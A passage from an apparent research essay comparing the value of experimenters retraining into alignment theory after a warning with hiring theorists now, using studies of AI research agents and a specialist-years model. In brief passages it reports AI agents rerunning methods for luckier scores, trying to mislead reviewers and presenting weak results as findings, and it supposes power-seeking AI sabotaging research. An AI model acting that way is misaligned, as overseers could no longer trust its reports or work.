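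The agents also had well-defined targets. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has no target when nobody has built a test for a problem, perhaps because the problem was too minor to notice in weaker models. Those problems matter most in a hard world. Reviewers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of these cases involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer. These agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so we can't infer much from the figure about agents that were.

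Agents have done much worse without a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computers for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers reviewed the resulting papers and clearly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

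The agents suggested sensible hypotheses, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Repeating one of the projects with a different model and software led to nearly all the same failures.

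Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. More capable models have come out since. But both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why agents did well in one and badly in the other. Like the Iterators that safety organisations prefer to hire, the agents could run experiments quickly, but they showed little research taste.

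AI has meanwhile become much better at the mathematics that most experimenters lack. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026 (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It also says that one of the most notable results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, did not follow the standard procedure. Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the collection.

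If the results hold up, an experimenter might not need years of mathematics to contribute to theory. She could state a conjecture and ask a model to prove it or find a counterexample. But she would still have to know which conjecture was worth stating, which she can't learn from a proof checker.

### Carlsmith on research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that automation will be easier in areas where people can evaluate the results. He distinguishes three kinds of research. The first aims only to improve a number. In the second, normal science (which for him includes mathematics), people can judge claims using experiments or proofs. The third, conceptual research, can't rely mainly on either, and he thinks fields like this, such as philosophy and futurism, have a much weaker record.

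Much empirical alignment research counts as normal science on this account, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. The Anthropic agents had a numerical score to improve, and OpenAI's model worked on proofs that could be checked. But being able to evaluate the work isn't always enough. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, reviewers easily saw that the papers were bad, and the agents still couldn't write good ones. Evaluation lets people reject bad research and may help them train a better system, but they can't automate the research well until they have that system.

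Carlsmith hopes to use automated experiments to make conceptual research easier to evaluate. For example, AI systems could help people review arguments, and researchers could test how well this works in subjects where they know the answer. Researchers could also study whether a system that behaves well on work people can check also behaves well on work they can't. He isn't sure how far such help can go, and finds it hard to imagine average online workers using it to judge new research in string theory.

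The plan becomes riskier if AI systems secretly seek power. Such a system might hold back its best ideas or sabotage the research, and people would have to check its work more strictly because they couldn't trust its intentions. A hard world might well contain such systems. Carlsmith also worries about ordinary shortages of time, money and staff. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who could give an AI system useful feedback.

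### Whether automation makes experimenters more valuable

Automation weakens the hedge if it makes the pool's skills cheap to replace. If agents can run most experiments for a few dollars an hour, a funder who takes a warning seriously could pay for far more agents than there are human experimenters to hire. Having 1,000 people trained to do the same work would then add little. Mathematicians might also lose much of their advantage, so the pool could become less useful without any other group of researchers becoming more useful.

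Automation could also make experienced people more valuable, because someone has to decide what the agents should do and whether to believe the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves. Experimenters already do similar work when they design a fair test or check a junior colleague's results. They could probably learn to supervise agents in months, which is soon enough to be useful under most of the shorter forecasts. On this view, the pool might help most after a warning by directing automated research, and few of its members would need to become theorists.

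The current evidence favours this more optimistic view for experimental work, at least for people who are good at choosing problems. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed better judgement far more than they needed another engineer. But the reviewers who recognised this had spent months on the same questions. An experimenter new to theory would lack that experience when an agent gave her a plausible argument about systems that nobody had built. She might accept a bad argument, and agents could produce such arguments faster than anyone could read them.

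Researchers could test this by giving experimenters and theorists the same AI-written alignment arguments, some with serious flaws that specialists had already identified, and seeing who noticed the flaws. If experimenters did nearly as well as theorists after a few months of preparation, having a pool of them would be valuable even with a short warning. If they approved most of the flawed arguments, adding more experimenters as reviewers would give people false confidence.

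People may also be useful as supervisors for only a short time. In Anthropic's study, starting from a human idea already made no measurable difference, and in the other study, the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. Once agents can act on that criticism, people will have less to add to research that experiments or proofs can settle. They would still have to judge the conceptual work, and years of running experiments prepare them least for that.

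## Comparing the pool with funding theorists now

A funder who worries that alignment will prove hard could pay more theorists today instead of waiting for experimenters to retrain. One way to compare the two options is to count the years of specialist work each would produce before a solution is needed.

### The calculation

Suppose the world is hard. The pool's expected yield is then the specialist-years it could supply after a warning, multiplied by the chance that a convincing warning arrives in time:

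d × N × s × q × (T − r)

Here d is the chance of a timely warning, N the pool's size, s the share who switch, q their retained productivity, T the years left after the warning and r the retraining time. The yield is zero if r exceeds T.

Theorists who start now don't need a warning. If a funder hires n of them L years before the warning, they produce n × (L + T) specialist-years. Setting the two yields equal gives the number of theorists who would match the pool:

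n = d × N × s × q × (T − r) / (L + T)

The table shows a cautious case and a favourable one. Both are illustrations, since nobody has measured most of the inputs. In each case the warning comes after two years and leaves three more, so L = 2 and T = 3. The pool has 600 people, the approximate total in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a tally of safety organisations.

| Input | Cautious | Favourable | Effect on the yield |
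|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a timely warning (d) | 0.5 | 0.8 | × 1.6 |
| Share who switch (s) | 0.1 | 0.3 | × 3 |
| Retained productivity (q) | 0.4 | 0.7 | × 1.75 |
| Retraining time (r) | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | × 1.67 |
| **Specialist-years from the pool** | **18** | **252** | **× 14** |
| **Theorists now who would match it** | **About 4** | **About 50** | **× 14** |

In the cautious case, 60 people switch and have a year and a half left after retraining. They work at 0.4 of a specialist's productivity, which makes 36 specialist-years, and the 50% chance of a warning halves this to 18. Four theorists hired now would produce 20 specialist-years. The Alignment Research Center has four people in the tally, so the whole pool would be worth about as much as a second team of that size.

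In the favourable case, 180 people switch, and the pool is worth about 50 theorists. That is four times the 12 in the tally of the entire field. Values midway between the two cases give 86 specialist-years, or about 17 theorists.

The available evidence is closer to the cautious values. The three researchers known to have moved directly from alignment experiments to theoretical or conceptual work had all studied theory or philosophy first, which suggests that few people will switch. Citation data on scientists who make the largest pivots imply that retained productivity is about 0.3, though that is probably too low. Even the cautious case may be too optimistic about retraining time, because some people think the hardest problems require years of technical study. If retraining took five years, the pool would produce nothing in either case.

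### Which inputs matter most

The share who switch makes the biggest difference. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3, with the other inputs at their cautious values, makes the pool worth about 11 theorists. Changing any one of the other three inputs instead makes the pool worth only about six.

But a higher switching rate would probably lower average productivity, because the people best suited to theory are likely to switch first. Suppose the first 60 people are 0.4 times as productive as a specialist and the next 120 only 0.2 times. Tripling the number of switchers then doubles the yield, from 18 specialist-years to 36. In the favourable case, many more people switch and they are also much better at the new work, which seems unlikely unless something else changes, such as the quality of AI tools for mathematics.

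The pool's size matters less than one might expect. Even if the tally missed half the field, the pool would be worth only about seven theorists in the cautious case. Growth would help even less, because at the tally's rate of 21% a year the pool would grow from 600 people to about 880 by the time of the warning, and many of the newcomers would be beginners.

The timing of the warning can matter more than any of this. If the deadline for a solution is fixed at five years from now, the pool loses 12 specialist-years for each year the warning is delayed in the cautious case, and about 100 in the favourable one. In the cautious case, a warning after three and a half years would be useless, while four theorists hired at the start would already have done 14 years of work by then.

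As T grows, retraining takes up a smaller part of it, and the matching number of theorists rises towards d × N × s × q, which is 12 in the cautious case and about 100 in the favourable one. So with cautious values, the pool is never worth more than 12 theorists hired now, even if the warning leaves decades.

The theorists' side of the comparison is also too simple. New theorists also need time to learn the subject. If each spent a year on this, it would take about five of them to match the pool in the cautious case and 63 in the favourable one. Developers might also ignore theoretical results until a warning convinced them that their own methods would fail. If the theorists' work were useless without a warning, it would take about seven and 63 theorists to match the pool. These corrections make the pool look better, but they are small compared with the gap between the two cases.

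### Who pays for the hedge

If funders and AI companies would pay for alignment experiments anyway, the pool costs nothing extra until the warning comes, whereas funding theorists now takes new money from the start. At no extra cost, the pool is worth having as insurance even if it provides the equivalent of only four theorists, and it would be very good value if it provided the equivalent of 50.

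But the hedge is a weak reason to expand empirical work. In the cautious case, each of the 600 experimenters adds an average of 0.03 specialist-years in a hard world, while a theorist hired now adds five. A funder would need about 170 more experimenters to match the protection from one more theorist, and 12 even in the favourable case. The results of the experiments therefore have to be worth nearly all of what the experiments cost.

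The hedge also stops being free after the warning. In the cautious case, 60 people draw salaries for three years and do 36 specialist-years of work, so each specialist-year costs five years of pay. In the favourable case, it costs 1.7 years of pay. Funders might accept this, since these people's old work would have lost much of its value, but the funders would need to have the money ready.

The comparison also assumes that a funder can find the theorists. Given the demand for UK AISI's grants and the size of Sequent's hiring plans, finding four more seems feasible. Hiring 50 would be much harder. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, talent will probably be scarcer than money, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well with so little time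 to start projects and train people. Experimenters who already understand alignment would then be more valuable than the formula implies, if they could retrain in months.

### Why a funder might want both

Specialist-years also aren't interchangeable when the work is sequential. Sixty people with a year and a half each can't finish a four-year line of research, but a theorist who starts now has five years. If the solution contains long sequential pieces, as Soares expects, the four theorists could be worth far more than the pool, even though the totals are about equal. If it consists mostly of separate problems like those UK AISI gives to specialists, the totals are a better guide to each group's value.

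Existing theorists can also make the pool more useful by teaching the people who switch. In the cautious case, 60 newcomers would join a field of 12 theorists, which is five per theorist. In the favourable case there would be 15 per theorist, and it is hard to see how anyone could retrain in six months with so little help. If each theorist can properly supervise three people, the current 12 could take on only 36.

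So a theorist hired now could also supervise researchers who switch to theory later. Suppose she supervises three who would otherwise have achieved nothing. Their expected output is 0.9 specialist-years in the cautious case and 4.2 in the favourable one. The favourable figure is close to the five she could produce by herself. This overstates her contribution, because some newcomers would manage alone and supervision takes time from her own research. But the more useful a funder expects the pool to be, the more reason there is to pay for theorists who could teach it. Without them, a sudden move into theory would reproduce the empirical field's shortage of mentors in a much smaller field.

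### Older arguments about timing

In a 2014 essay on the timing of labour, written long before there was a large pool of alignment researchers, Ord put rough numbers on the risk that early work will address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. He thought that specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, whereas an early hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.

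By these numbers, training flexible people is better than doing specific work early. But Ord made an exception for early research that attracts people, wins academic respect or shows whether a danger is real. Empirical alignment work has arguably done all three. One commenter on the essay thought Ord still undervalued direct work, because a movement that only talks about doing research attracts people who like to talk about it.

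But the essay assumed that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A theorist hired two years before a warning faces much less risk of working on the wrong thing. Even if all her work before the warning turned out to be worthless, she would still have the three years after it, with no need to retrain. On that assumption, six theorists would match the pool in the cautious case and 84 in the favourable one.

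Experimenters may also not be the more flexible group. If other theorists could learn enough machine learning in a few months to get started, as Christiano did, they could help in both easy and hard worlds, while many experimenters could help only in easy ones. Ord's argument would then favour hiring people with theoretical training, whichever kind of work they did first.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, argued that uncertainty about timing is a reason to do more direct research early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the five decades after that. Only people already working can prepare for AI that arrives early, while many others will have a chance to prepare if it arrives late.

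His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that situation, he argues, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so doubling the work adds about the same amount each time. One extra unit of work is therefore worth about 1/x, where x is the total. The value of extra work for early AI, relative to late AI, is the product of three ratios:

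- how likely early AI is compared with late AI
- how relevant today's work is to early AI compared with late AI
- how much total work late AI will receive compared with early AI

Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at his institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, which implies that extra work for early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work for late AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely. A second model, which assumed that work done now attracts more work later, made work for late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two results, and noted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the answer.

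Similarly, the pool is useful only if a warning leaves enough time to retrain, and in that case other people could also retrain or enter the field. If the warning comes late or never, only people already doing theory can help. Hardly anyone is doing it, so each additional person should make an unusually large difference, with the first few hires adding the most. Suppose the 12 existing theorists will do 60 specialist-years of work over five years, ignore any earlier work, and assume that usefulness grows with the logarithm of total work. Adding 252 specialist-years is then only about six times as useful as adding 18, although it is 14 times as much work.

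Cotton-Barratt also suggested that a portfolio of separate efforts might be better than a single strategy meant to work in every scenario. Relying on experimenters to become theorists is one such strategy. Forethought similarly argues that research aimed at AI arriving soon builds a community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer, but that postponing all of the slower work has drawbacks.

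In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He sees about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its expected value. He wants the overall portfolio to include foundational research and major career changes, both of which are slow. He also thinks direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes it more valuable today. An experimenter who would be willing to retrain after a warning could consider starting now instead of waiting for one.

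### Making the pool a better hedge

Funders and employers could try to improve the pool before any warning arrives, for example through rotations into theory, part-time theory, joint projects, or agreed conditions for switching. Nobody seems to have tested any of these on alignment researchers, but the formula gives a rough idea of what each would have to achieve.

**Rotations.** Sending all 600 people to a theory group for three months would take 150 person-years and overwhelm the 12 theorists. Sending 60 volunteers would take 15 person-years. If these were exactly the people who would later switch, and the rotation cut their remaining retraining by three months and raised their productivity from 0.4 to 0.5, the cautious yield would rise from 18 specialist-years to 26, a gain of 8. Hiring three theorists for five years would take the same amount of labour and produce 15 specialist-years,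 so the rotation is the worse choice if judged only as preparation.

The better reason for a rotation is that some people might keep working on theory. If five of the 60 proved good at it and worked at 70% of a specialist's productivity for the rest of the five years, they would add about 17 specialist-years even if no warning came. The others would learn before an emergency that theory doesn't suit them, which is also useful.

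Rotations probably work best early in a career. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, doctoral students who had changed field published about as much as those who hadn't and were cited about as often. On average, though, they graduated at a rate about 11% lower at any given time. This is a much smaller setback than established scientists face when they change field, although the university had chosen these students and gave them years to catch up.

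**Part-time theory.** An experimenter who spends one day a week on theory for two years gets about five months of full-time practice. For 60 people, that uses 24 years of working time. If it shortened each person's retraining by five months, it would add only about five specialist-years in the cautious case. One day a week is also a poor way to learn theory, because a problem may need weeks of uninterrupted thought. Part-time theory makes more sense for an experimenter who already has a doctorate in mathematics and wants to maintain her skills.

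An experimenter and a theorist could work together on a question that needs both, such as whether a mathematical estimate of a network's rare outputs is accurate for a real language model. The experimenter would see how a theorist chooses assumptions, and the theorist would learn whether those assumptions fit real models. The result might be useful even if alignment turns out to be easy, so little effort would be wasted on the training in that case.

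A theorist who had worked with someone could also vouch for her later. Such recommendations seemed to help the doctoral applicants who changed subject, although the effect was statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures of distance, and not on the main one. Joint projects take theorists' time, so 12 theorists could run a few dozen at most.

Researchers, employers and funders could write down in advance what evidence would make them switch from empirical work to theory. For example, they might agree that they are probably in a hard world if three successive fixes for deception each work in testing and then fail in the next, more capable model. A funder could promise three years' salary to a set number of researchers if this happened, and a theory group could promise to take them on.

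This is the cheapest of the four proposals, and it could improve the inputs that matter most. People who have promised to switch and know who will pay them are more likely to do it. Doubling the switching rate from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the yield, unless the extra people were less productive. An agreement could also save months of argument about what the evidence means. If it brought the decision forward by six months, the pool would gain 6 specialist-years in the cautious case and 50 in the favourable one.

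The condition is hard to choose because a precise one may miss the evidence that eventually appears, especially if models learn to hide their failures, and a vague one lets everyone decide afterwards that it hasn't been met. Moving 60 people for three years on a false alarm would also take 180 person-years away from experiments that might have been enough. A funder could limit this loss by moving people in stages. When the first condition was met, a few volunteers with theoretical training would move, since they would become useful soonest and could teach the next group if the evidence got worse.
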